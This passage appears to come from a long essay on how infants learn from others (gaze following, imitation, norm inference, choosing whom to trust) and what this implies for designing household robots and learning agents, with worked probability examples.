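How much an infant gains by following a caregiver's gaze depends on how well the gaze predicts where the target is. Suppose, more simply than in the simulation, that a toy is in one of ten places and the caregiver always looks at one of them. An infant who guesses finds the toy 10% of the time. If the caregiver looks at the toy 75% of the time, an infant who follows her gaze finds it 75% of the time, while each of the other nine places has only about a 3% chance of holding it. If she looks at the toy only 10% of the time, every place is equally likely and her gaze is useless. At 5%, the infant would do slightly better to look anywhere else.

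In the simulation, the infant hardly learned to follow gaze when the caregiver looked at the target 25% of the time, probably because its partly random choices swamped such a small advantage over chance. Low accuracy can also represent an infant with poor eyesight, who often misjudges which way the caregiver's head is turned even if she always looks at the target. A robot with a blurry camera would have the same problem.

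With the standard settings, the infant spent 49% of its time looking at the caregiver and 14% looking at the target. Triesch and colleagues then made the caregiver's face unpleasant, with a reward of −1, to imitate the aversion to eye contact that some autistic people report. The infant now looked at the caregiver 1% of the time and almost never followed her gaze. It still slowly learned where to look when her head turned, but it rarely used this knowledge because that required looking at her face first. This resembles a finding that autistic children can follow gaze when asked, though they may rarely do it on their own.

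Making the face very rewarding also caused problems. One setting, meant to imitate the strong interest in faces in Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, gave a reward of 5 for the face and 0.5 for the target. The infant spent 51% of its time looking at the caregiver and only 5% looking at the target. The face was worth so much more than anything else that where the infant looked in between hardly affected its total reward. A caregiver-directed drive can therefore be so strong that an agent prefers looking at its caregiver to looking at anything the caregiver looks at, and so learns little about its surroundings.

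Faster habituation sped up learning because the infant shifted its gaze more often. Without habituation, the infant still learned, but very slowly. A delay of one to three steps before each gaze shift slowed learning or prevented it, since the target had often moved by the time the infant looked.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes gaze hard to follow. Each head position corresponds to exactly one place, and the caregiver never responds to the infant. Jasso and colleagues built a later version with distances, distracting objects and a caregiver who sometimes leaves the room, and it reproduces the order in which human infants improve. Neither version shows that infants learn this way, but together they show that gaze following does not require an inborn understanding of other minds.

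### A robot's prediction, tested in infants

The roboticist Yukie Nagai and colleagues taught a real robot to follow gaze. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the training. A person sat in front of the robot's camera, held up an object and looked at it. A neural network turned the image of the person's face into a movement of the robot's head. If the object ended up in the middle of the robot's view, the program left the network unchanged. Otherwise, it made small random changes to the network's connections, so that movements that missed became less likely.

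The robot learned to follow gaze left and right before it learned to follow it up and down, because the images of the face varied more from side to side and gave the network more to learn from. Natural pedagogy doesn't predict this order, since an infant who understands that somebody is referring to something should look up as readily as sideways.

Silverstein and colleagues tested the prediction with 40 infants aged 12 months, 20 aged six months and 20 aged 18 months. The infants saw a face with identical objects above, below, left and right of it, and then only the face's eyes moved. The 12-month-olds spent 34% of their time looking at objects on the one the eyes had turned towards when the eyes moved sideways, but 18% when they moved up or down. Chance would give 25%. The infants had no trouble looking up or down when an object appeared above or below the centre of the screen, so the difference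 was not due to the effort of moving their own eyes.

This supports only part of the prediction. The 18-month-olds scored 34% for sideways looks and 17% for vertical ones, so the study did not include infants old enough to follow vertical gaze. Silverstein and colleagues report that six-month-olds did not beat chance in either direction, but this is hard to interpret because their average scores, 33% and 34%, were as high as the older infants' sideways score and do not match the published tests against chance. The difference between directions may also have other causes. Sideways eye movements are easier to see because they expose more of the white of the eye, although the infants did worst with upward looks, which also expose a lot of white. Adults facing a baby may also look sideways more often.

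### Children who do not follow eyes

Blind children cannot follow anyone's gaze, so studying them can help test whether a learner needs gaze following. Cotuk Yucel and Ozdemir (2026), in *Joint Attention and Play Development in Toddlers with Severe Visual Impairment*, compared 17 toddlers who could not perceive light with 20 sighted toddlers at the same level of language development. They adapted the tasks so that turning towards a sound or a touch counted as a response. The blind toddlers responded to an average of 0.47 out of three attempts to draw their attention to something, and the sighted toddlers responded to 2.95. The blind toddlers also initiated joint attention less often and did much less pretend play.

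Yet the blind toddlers had the same level of language and were on average only about two months older. Children can evidently learn what words refer to without following gaze. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, a review of earlier research, concludes that blind children do achieve joint attention, though often later and in different ways. A blind child may keep still to listen or lean towards an object, and *Visual Autism* notes that no standard test would count such behaviour as joint attention. Some of the gap may therefore come from the measurements. A robot with poor vision could perhaps also share attention through sound and touch, if the people around it learned to recognize its responses.

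Autistic children can usually see where people are looking but often follow gaze less. Parsons, Bedford and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Following and Attention to Objects in Infants at Familial Risk*, cite earlier work linking this to lower language scores. According to the social-motivation theory of autism, this happens because autistic children find people less rewarding, so they look at them less and miss chances to learn. If the theory is right, it would be strong evidence that a caregiver-directed drive matters, because it would show what happens when the drive is weak.

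However, the theory has serious problems. Ishikawa and colleagues cite two studies that found no difference between autistic and non-autistic children in how rewarding social images were. They also cite evidence that infants who later received an autism diagnosis followed gaze normally, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that weak social reward disrupts learning from the start. Looking away also need not mean a lack of interest. Some autistic people find eye contact unpleasant, and parents of blind children can mistake a turned head for indifference.

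The simulation by Triesch and colleagues also makes it harder to infer low social reward from poor gaze following, because slow shifts of attention, poor perception of head direction and an unusual learning rate all produced similar deficits. They therefore advise against using poor gaze following to define a disorder. Autism shows that children can develop along different routes, but it does not isolate the effect of removing a social drive.

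### What a glance leaves out

Infants use other people's gaze to work out which object a new word refers to. *The development of social learning*, a 2024 review, adds that following someone's gaze to an object makes infants process the object more thoroughly and like it more. It is less clear whether gaze is more effective than other things that catch an infant's attention. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of research on gaze and language, found few experiments that compared them, and the results conflict.

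Someone's gaze reveals what they are attending to, which may be something they love, fear or want to get rid of. Liking what other people look at works well with toys, but people also look at wasps, stains and pans that are about to boil over, and a household robot that treated looking as a sign of liking would wrongly conclude that its owner liked these too. Human infants partly solve this problem by the end of their first year, when they start to use a caregiver's expression to decide how to respond to something unfamiliar. When a parent looks at the stove and frowns, the infant can tell that something is wrong with the stove.

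In the simulation by Triesch and colleagues, the infant follows the caregiver's gaze because it leads to things the infant itself finds interesting. The caregiver's likes and dislikes play no part. When the target's reward was zero or negative, gaze following did not develop. Real infants also lose interest. In one experiment that Triesch and colleagues describe, 12- and 18-month-olds followed an adult's gaze less and less over as few as 12 trials, and the decline was steeper when the objects were all the same than when they were new and distinctive.

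A robot that followed gaze only to find interesting sights would soon stop checking why its owner kept glancing at the stove, because the stove looks the same every day. It would not check even on the day the owner had left a burner on.

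## Copying others and inferring rules from what they do

A child can learn that the burner matters by following a parent's glance, and learn what to do about it by watching the parent turn it off and doing the same. Newer evidence suggests that babies learn to copy, partly from parents who copy them. Psychologists had long believed that babies copy other people from birth, which would make copying an obvious ability for an engineer to build in.

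### Do newborns imitate?

A baby can see its own hand and compare it with an adult's, but it cannot see its own tongue. To copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, it must match the movement it sees to the feeling of moving its own tongue. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the correspondence problem. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought infants needed most of their first year to solve it.

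*Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977) reported that babies two to three weeks old could already imitate an adult's gestures. In the first experiment, an adult showed six babies four gestures, including sticking out the tongue and opening the mouth, and kept a blank face for 20 seconds after each. Judges watched videos of the babies without knowing which gesture each had seen, and tended to identify it correctly. But the adult sometimes repeated a gesture for a baby who wasn't looking, and could have stopped repeating it when the baby matched it by chance.

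In Meltzoff and Moore's second experiment, 12 babies sucked on a pacifier while an adult demonstrated an expression, then had 150 seconds to respond after the adult removed it. They stuck out their tongues more after seeing the adult stick out a tongue than after seeing an open mouth, and opened their mouths more after seeing an open mouth. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that humans are born with a common mental code for movements they see and movements they feel themselves make.

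Nearly forty years later, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. Each infant saw nine gestures and two moving objects, so the researchers could compare each gesture with ten alternatives. The 64 infants with enough data to follow over time stuck out their tongues more often when they saw someone do the same than when they saw a hand, a box or a face making sounds. But they did so just as often when they saw an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. For none of the nine gestures did infants copy the gesture more often than they produced it in response to every alternative. If the researchers had compared the tongue gesture only with the open mouth, as many earlier studies did, they would have found apparent imitation at one week and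 at nine weeks.

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in this study. Some infants were drowsy, the demonstrations were short, and one of the gestures was an "ee" sound that newborns cannot make. Meltzoff and colleagues also re-analysed the data and found that, at all four ages, infants stuck out their tongues more when they saw someone else do it than they did on average for the ten alternatives, by between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations.

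Their statistical complaint is partly fair. If ten independent comparisons each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all ten will succeed only about 11% of the time. But the three failed comparisons all involved silent, expressive faces, so the failures were not scattered at random. Averaging those faces with boxes and hands hides this pattern, and a baby who stuck out its tongue at any lively, silent face would pass the new test. That explanation is also incomplete, because Oostenbroek and colleagues could not say why babies stuck out their tongues less at faces making sounds.

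*Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 336 results from 26 articles, did not settle whether newborns imitate. It found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations in favour of imitation, but the results varied a great deal between studies. None of 13 features of method explained the variation, though the researchers' affiliation was associated with it. Some laboratories may have a technique that nobody has written down, or they may have made flexible choices in analysis that produced an effect where none exists. Neither side is neutral, since several members of the 2016 team worked on the meta-analysis and Meltzoff led the re-analysis of data that contradicted his own work.

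Some studies still report imitation in newborns. Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 infants within three days of birth and found that they matched tongue protrusion. *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* (Richmond, Parrett and colleagues, 2026) mentions that many laboratories are preparing a joint replication. The case for a general inborn ability to imitate is currently weak, and the case for a tongue response is somewhat better. Even that response may not matter much for later learning. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) followed 71 infants from the 2016 study to 18 months and found that their tongue scores did not predict later imitation or joint attention.

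### Learning to copy by being copied

If imitation is learned, babies must somehow learn which of their own movements goes with which sight. Parents may teach them this without meaning to. When a baby smiles and the parent smiles back, the baby feels a smile and sees one at almost the same moment. In the Associative Sequence Learning model, which Cecilia Heyes helped to develop, such pairings gradually link the sight of a movement to the motor command that produces it. The learner needs no concept of similarity and no special imitation module.

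Babies get plenty of these pairings. In *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy*, de Klerk, Lamy-Yang and Southgate (2018) filmed mothers playing with their four-month-olds and found that the mothers copied about a third of the babies' facial movements within three seconds. They also measured tiny muscle movements in the babies' faces as they watched videos of other people. Among 27 infants, those whose mothers copied them more also mimicked the people in the videos more. The correlation was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between infants, and it could arise because sociable parents pass on genes for sociability.

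Richmond and colleagues gave one group of four-month-olds a toy with a mirror for about 20 minutes a day, and another group the same toy with the mirror covered. After two weeks, the mirror group showed more activity in a brain area that controls facial movement when they watched other babies' faces, but they did not mimic those faces any more than the other group. The brain result is uncertain because 34 of the 52 infants in that analysis lacked usable recordings from before they received the toy.

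The model has better support in adults. Watching someone move an index finger normally activates the muscles of the viewer's own index finger. If people practise moving their little finger whenever they see an index finger move, seeing that movement later activates the muscles of their little finger more. Experience can evidently change the link between seeing a movement and making it, though this does not prove that experience created the link.

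An engineer who accepts that imitation is learned does not have to write an imitation module, but does have to supply somebody who copies the robot. A robot that can smile would need people who smile back at the right moments. It would be hard to find anyone who could copy a robot with wheels and a gripper.

### Copying a goal, and copying everything

At 14 months, infants sometimes seem to copy only what makes sense. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király had infants watch an adult switch on a light by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands lay free on the table, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself. Gergely and colleagues reasoned that infants thought the adult with the blanket used her forehead because her hands were busy, but that the adult with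 free hands must have had some reason to prefer it.

The blanket may have drawn the infants' attention away from the head movement. In *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues changed how noticeable the surroundings were in both conditions and got the opposite of the pattern that rational imitation predicts. Other researchers, including Bekkering himself, have pointed out that an infant needs its hands on the table to lean forward safely, and that only the adult with free hands showed how. The head-touch experiment is therefore poor evidence that infants reason about why people act as they do.

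Older children often copy steps that visibly achieve nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), a demonstrator showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in a lower hole to fetch the reward. With an opaque box, both species copied both steps. With a clear box, which made it visible that the first step did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip that step, but the children still copied it.

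Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop preschoolers from copying unnecessary steps. They praised the children for pointing out such steps and later told them not to copy anything silly. The children still copied useless steps on new boxes, even when they thought the experiment was over. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result, even when they can see that a step does nothing.

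The children's habit of copying steps that have no obvious purpose has advantages. Cassava root contains cyanide, and people in many parts of Africa and South America make it safe through a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying. Few of them know why each step works. A child who skipped every step without an obvious purpose might poison the family.

### From one action to a rule

Children may also copy useless steps because they think people are supposed to do them. Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, found that three- and five-year-olds protested when a puppet left out a useless step they had learned. A false belief that the step is needed to get the reward could explain why a child performs it, but less easily why the child objects when someone else gets the reward without it.

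In the protest experiment, reported in *The sources of normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing". A puppet then said it would dax but did something else. Many three-year-olds told it that this was not how the game went, while two-year-olds protested less explicitly. Children seldom objected to the same movement when the puppet had not claimed to be playing. They had learned that the rule belonged to the game, not just that adults dislike a certain movement.

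Children can infer a rule from what someone does without being taught it. In *Young children see a single action and infer a social norm* (2016), by Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, three-year-olds saw an adult do something new with some objects, with no sign that it was the correct way. When a puppet later handled the objects differently, the children corrected it. In an earlier experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, whether children inferred a rule depended on whether the adult acted as if the action were familiar or as if making it up on the spot. The eye contact and special speech emphasized in natural pedagogy made no difference.

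One deliberate act is very weak evidence for a rule, since the adult might have acted out of boredom or because they are left-handed. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" because they so readily treat one person's action as something everyone should do. This helps children learn local customs quickly, but it also leads them to invent rules nobody holds.

### Does reward drive copying?

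The ability to copy others does not explain why people do it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does not settle whether children inherit a drive to copy or copy so eagerly because adults have rewarded them with approval.

Byrnes, whose work on social drives opened the discussion, thinks human imitation always traces back to reward, in that people copy because they want to. A child may copy a parent opening the biscuit tin because the child already wants a biscuit. The same child may take up whistling because an admired older sister does it, and here a social drive has created a new desire. On this view, a machine with no such drives would copy only what served goals it already had.

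Associative learning offers a rival account. The adults in the finger experiments came to link a sight with a movement because the two occurred together, without deciding to activate a muscle. A child might pick up an accent, a posture or even a way of categorizing the world in much the same way. But honesty is harder to explain this way, because every society has people who know they could lie and decide not to, and something has to make them prefer honesty at that moment.

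Association and reward can often explain the same observations. When a mother copies her baby's smile, the baby sees a smile that matches its own and also gets a pleasant response. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* treats being imitated as a social reward that could itself teach babies to imitate. Association probably explains much of how people are able to copy, and reward much of when they choose to. Engineers can separate the two. A program trained only to reproduce what people do will reproduce their bad habits as readily as their good ones, whereas one that copies for reward may stop as soon as copying is no longer rewarded.

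### How a machine can copy

The most direct method is behaviour cloning. A programmer records what a person did in each situation, then trains a network to maximize the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to action a in situation s. Training requires no reward and no information about what the person wanted.

Small errors can grow quickly when a robot learns by copying a person. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of erring at each step, and its first error takes it into a situation the person never faced, from which it cannot recover. Over a 100-step task, it will average about 37 bad steps, compared with one for a robot that recovers immediately. Engineers can reduce the problem by letting the robot act and asking the person what they would have done in the situations it reaches.

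A machine can instead infer the person's goal and choose its own way to achieve it, using the inverse reinforcement learning described earlier. For the light and the forehead, the calculation follows Gergely's reasoning. If the adult's hands are busy, she would use her head whether or not she preferred to, so the action isn't evidence of a preference. If her hands are free, it is strong evidence that she prefers to use her head. A robot that inferred goals this way would skip the useless poke at the clear box, but it might also skip soaking the cassava.

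A machine can learn rules by applying Bayes' rule to what people do. For example, a robot in a house where people dry the dishes by hand might start with a 20% belief that a rule requires this. People dry by hand 95% of the time if there is a rule and half the time if there is none, so each evening of hand-drying multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After five such evenings in a row, the robot's belief rises to 86%.

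The robot has left out a third possibility, that everyone in the house dries by hand out of habit because they find it easier. This habit would also produce hand-drying 95% of the time, so watching for even a hundred evenings would not change the odds between rule and habit.

A breach is more informative than compliance. Suppose people object to 60% of breaches when there is a rule and 2% when there is only a habit. If a robot thinks the two equally likely, one objection raises its belief in a rule to about 97%, and silence lowers it to about 29%. People's sacrifices are also evidence of rules. A hungry guest who leaves the last slice of cake probably isn't leaving it because she dislikes cake. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume others pursue their own desires within a shared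 set of rules, and that infer those rules from compliance and violation. Newcomers learned an existing group's rules quickly, and groups that began with different beliefs could settle on common ones.

### Agents that learn from an expert

A machine can also learn how to learn from others. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) put agents in a simulated landscape with coloured spheres. An agent earned reward by visiting the spheres in the correct order, which was hidden from it and changed each episode. An expert who knew the order was often present. Through reinforcement learning, the agents learned to follow the expert, and later to remember the route and continue it after the expert had gone. They could also learn from a human player, although they were trained without human data.

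The researchers scored the agents with this formula:

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout, leaves halfway or never appears. The metric is 0 for an agent that ignores the expert. It is ½ + ¼, or 0.75, for an agent that follows perfectly but scores nothing once the expert leaves. It is 1 for an agent that follows perfectly and remembers everything, provided the agent scores nothing when the expert never appears.

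The agents had a memory, practised in many different landscapes and trained with experts who sometimes vanished. They also learned to predict where the expert was, a task that works much like a social-attention prior. Such help seems to matter. In the simpler worlds of an earlier study, *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021), ordinary reinforcement learners mostly failed to learn from experts until the researchers added a prediction task and adjusted the training environment.

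Following the expert led these agents to reward, so they did not have to want its approval. An agent also lost points for a wrong sphere, so it could in principle discover that an expert was unreliable. A household robot gets no such score when it copies a family's way of treating guests. It would need another way to judge the people it copies, and one model for that is how children choose whom to trust.

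### When the rule is pointless

People follow and enforce many rules that do no obvious good, such as which fork to use. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) found that such rules can help a group learn useful ones. In the study, simulated agents gathered berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it left a visible mark, and other agents earned reward for punishing anyone who had the mark.

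Agents avoided the poison better when eating it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the group's results further. The extra rule gave agents more practice at punishing, which helped because agents learned to obey taboos only after others had learned to enforce them.

A newcomer can also learn from pointless rules whether a group enforces its rules. If people break a serious rule once a month and a dress code every day, the dress code provides far more chances to see what happens to offenders. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) use a simulation to argue that silly rules that take little effort to follow make a system of norms more robust for this reason. They suggest that AI systems may need to represent such rules to fit into human groups.

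The benefit in the berry world depended on someone having made the poisonous berry taboo. With one useful taboo and one useless one, a punished agent could do no better than chance at judging whether the forbidden berry was dangerous. Enforcement doesn't protect against harmful rules either. An agent has reason to obey whenever it would lose less by obeying than the chance of punishment times its severity, regardless of how the rule affects anyone's welfare. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed mathematically that if people also punish those who fail to punish, a group can sustain almost any behaviour, even one that harms those who do it and benefits nobody.

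Suppose the robot joins a family that rinses raw chicken in the sink. Every adult does it, and the grandmother scolds anyone who forgets. The robot would be right to infer that the family has a rule. But rinsing chicken splashes bacteria around the kitchen, so a robot that obeyed the rule could make people ill, and one that enforced it would teach the children to do the same. Watching the family longer would only make the robot more confident that the rule exists. To conclude that the rule is bad, it would have to learn about bacteria and care more about the family's health than about following its customs.

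## Choosing whom to learn from

A visiting nurse could tell the robot that rinsing chicken spreads bacteria, and the grandmother could reply that it makes the meat cleaner. The robot cannot see bacteria, so it would have to decide whom to believe. The grandmother means well but is mistaken. Someone in another household might lie to the robot on purpose. Children can be misled in the same ways because they learn so much from other people. They would be safer if they could tell early on who is kind, or notice who keeps getting things wrong.

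### Do babies prefer helpers?

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies judge strangers by how they treat others. The babies watched a climber, a wooden shape with eyes, try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up the hill, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the babies both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Many readers took this as a sign that humans are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

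Other psychologists noticed that the climber bounced, and suggested that babies liked whichever character was paired with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the two explanations and argued that the babies' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, then repeated the original experiment with 32 somewhat older infants and detailed advice from Hamlin, and found that 16 of the infants chose the helper.

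Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, later ran a much larger replication, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and included 567 of them in the analysis. When the characters helped or hindered a climber, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so the result is very hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which 26 out of 28 infants chose the helper.

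All 37 laboratories used the same method, so the method could be at fault. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, also mention the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible influence and say they could not separate these explanations.

Other methods have given more favourable results. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies pairs of looping videos and concluded that newborns already prefer simple kind acts to unkind ones. The study tested 90 babies, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. They also cite a meta-analysis that still finds a preference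 for helpers when the failed replications are included. Hamlin took part in both experiments, so it would help if an unconnected laboratory repeated them.

The hill experiment no longer provides good evidence for an inborn moral sense, though its failure does not show that babies have none. Even a reliable preference for helpers would fall well short of a moral sense. A baby might reach for the helper because it expects to benefit, and might look longer at a kind act out of surprise or interest.

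Such a preference would also give little protection against a bad teacher, because people are rarely kind or unkind all the time. Woo and colleagues showed infants puppets that behaved one way four times and the opposite way once. When the exception came last, only one of the planned analyses found a preference for the kinder puppet, and when it came first, none did. An 11-month-old who cannot handle one exception in five acts could not reliably assess a parent.

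### What infants expect of a caregiver

Babies may care less about who is good than about who cares about whom. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, tested whether 14- and 15-month-olds who see someone help learn that the helper is good or that the helper cares about the one being helped. The infants watched one character (the helper) help another push a boulder uphill, and a third (the hinderer) push them both back down. Later, a wall blocked the character with the boulder, and either the helper or the hinderer moved the wall. The 52 infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the hinderer moved it and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, which suggests that help from the hinderer surprised them.

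Another group saw the same events, except that a newcomer was stuck behind the wall. For this group, the times were 19.4 and 19.6 seconds. The infants apparently expected the helper to keep helping its old partner but had no such expectation about a stranger. The new character may instead have made the events harder to follow, though Pepe and colleagues report another experiment suggesting that infants can work out which of several partners a helper cares about most.

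Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, propose that babies have an intuitive theory of care before they can talk. On this view, babies expect care to be intimate, altruistic and asymmetric, meaning that a more capable person looks after a less capable one and wants nothing in return. In one experiment, a small character danced with a large one and with another small one, touching both. When the first small character cried, infants looked first and longest at the large one, as if expecting it to help. They did not show this pattern if the dancers had never touched, and they had no clear expectation about who would comfort a large character.

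Sharing food seems to work like touch. Infants of eight to ten months saw one woman share a slice of orange with a puppet, mouth to mouth, and another roll a ball back and forth with it. When the puppet cried, they looked first, and for longer, at the woman who had shared the orange. Ciftci, Kominsky and Csibra (2025), in *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, repeated this with 50 infants, compared with 20 in the original study. These infants also looked longer at the woman who had shared the orange, but only 29 looked at her first, which is close to chance.

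Infants also use their parents to learn about strangers. In another experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, babies watched their parent imitate one of two puppets, and later looked at that puppet when a voice called their name. When somebody else's parent imitated the puppet, the babies looked at both puppets equally.

It is unclear how much of this babies learn from how they are cared for. Nearly all the infants studied lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, and all had months of experience with their parents. In one study, securely attached infants were surprised when a large shape ignored a small crying one, while insecurely attached infants had different expectations. A baby whose cries go unanswered may come to expect no response. In any case, these expectations help a baby find the person most likely to come when it cries, but that person can still be wrong about other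 things.

### A parent's face at the edge

Psychologists call it social referencing when an infant uses a parent's expression to decide what to do, as the toddler does at the stove. The best-known demonstration uses a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface that seems to drop away under the glass. In James Sorce and colleagues' 1985 version, the drop was shallow enough to leave one-year-olds unsure whether to cross, and the mother stood on the far side. Fourteen of 19 infants crossed when she smiled, and none of 17 crossed when she looked afraid.

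When there was no drop, few infants looked to their mother, and those who saw a frightened face hesitated but crossed anyway. Infants therefore rely on a parent's expression mainly when they can't tell what to do from what they see. This gives them some protection against a parent who is wrong about whether a floor is safe, but much less against one who is wrong about how to treat guests, because a child cannot see the answer to that.

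Infants consult strangers as well as their parents. In one experiment that Corriveau, Harris and colleagues describe in *Young children's trust in their mother's claims*, a mother's expression had more influence than a stranger's on how infants approached a toy spider. In another, 18-month-olds were more likely to copy what someone did with a new object if they had overheard a stranger approve of it than if the stranger had disapproved. Infants may look to a parent for comfort and to anyone available for information, and it is hard to tell from an infant's glance which they want.

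### Familiar or accurate?

Babies can notice when somebody is unreliable. *The development of social learning* describes an experiment in which babies saw two faces. One always looked at the box where an animal was about to appear, while the other looked at the correct box only one time in four. Eight-month-olds looked longer at the places the reliable face had looked. The babies knew neither face, and they saw where the animal appeared moments after the face looked.

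Children take longer to hold mistakes against a familiar adult. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) showed films of two preschool teachers to 61 children aged three to five. One teacher was from the child's own school and the other was from a different school. The teachers gave conflicting names to odd objects such as a rubber squeegee, which one called a "snegg" and the other a "hoon". At all three ages, the children preferred to ask their own teacher and to accept her answer.

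The teachers then named four everyday objects. One got them all right, and the other made mistakes such as calling a spoon a duck. For half the children, their own teacher was the one who made the mistakes. When the teachers went back to naming odd objects, three-year-olds trusted their own teacher about as much as before, even if she had been wrong. Four-year-olds no longer preferred her in that case, and five-year-olds lost the most trust. The three-year-olds could tell the names were wrong, since every three-year-old in the first experiment named all four everyday objects correctly.

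Children's bond with a parent also seems to affect how they weigh the parent's word against other evidence. Corriveau and colleagues followed 147 children whose attachment to their mothers had been classified at 15 months, based on how they behaved when their mothers left the room and came back. When the children were about five, their mother and a stranger gave them different names for hybrid animals in pictures. If the animal was half cow and half horse, children generally accepted their mother's name for it. If it was three-quarters bird and one-quarter fish, and their mother called it a fish, they generally sided with the stranger.

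Securely attached children adjusted in this way most clearly. Insecure-avoidant children, who had tended to keep away from their mothers as infants, relied on her less whatever the picture showed. Insecure-resistant children, who had tended to cling to their mothers, relied on her more, even when what they saw suggested she was wrong. The result for resistant children is uncertain because there were only nine of them, and the study cannot show that attachment caused the differences. Still, the findings fit the idea that a good bond leaves a child free to disagree with the caregiver.

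Children also judge people by cues that are easier to fake than a track record. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, by Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), reports that children as young as four preferred a speaker who made an informative claim ("a dibleur is a bird") to one who said only that a dibleur is a dibleur. The children had no evidence that the first speaker was right, though they preferred the second when the first speaker's claims were clearly false. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, by Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), reports that four- and five-year-olds preferred confident speakers to hesitant ones. When the confident speaker had been wrong before, older children were more likely to choose the hesitant one. A liar who sounded informed and confident would probably convince a child who had no way to check the claims.

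### Weighing two teachers by their record

A robot can do what the five-year-olds did by keeping count. Suppose it estimates how often a teacher is right as

r = (a + c)/(a + b + n)

where n is the number of the teacher's claims it has checked and c is the number that were right. The numbers a and b stand for right and wrong claims that it imagines having seen beforehand. They are its prior, and the larger they are, the less each new claim matters.

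Start with a = b = 1 for both the grandmother and the nurse, which puts each of them at 0.5. The robot then checks ten claims from each, about things it can test, such as how long the rice takes. The grandmother is right four times and the nurse eight. Their estimates become 5/12, or 0.42, and 9/12, or 0.75. If they now disagree about the chicken, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the nurse are

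(0.75/0.25) ÷ (0.42/0.58) ≈ 4.2

so the robot gives her an 81% chance of being right.

If the robot instead starts with a strong prior in favour of the grandmother, with a = 95 and b = 5, the same ten claims lower its estimate for her only from 0.95 to 99/110, or 0.90. The odds in favour of the nurse fall to 1 to 3, so the robot gives her a 25% chance. If both women keep up the same accuracy, the robot still slightly prefers the grandmother after 40 checked claims from each, but prefers the nurse by the 45th.

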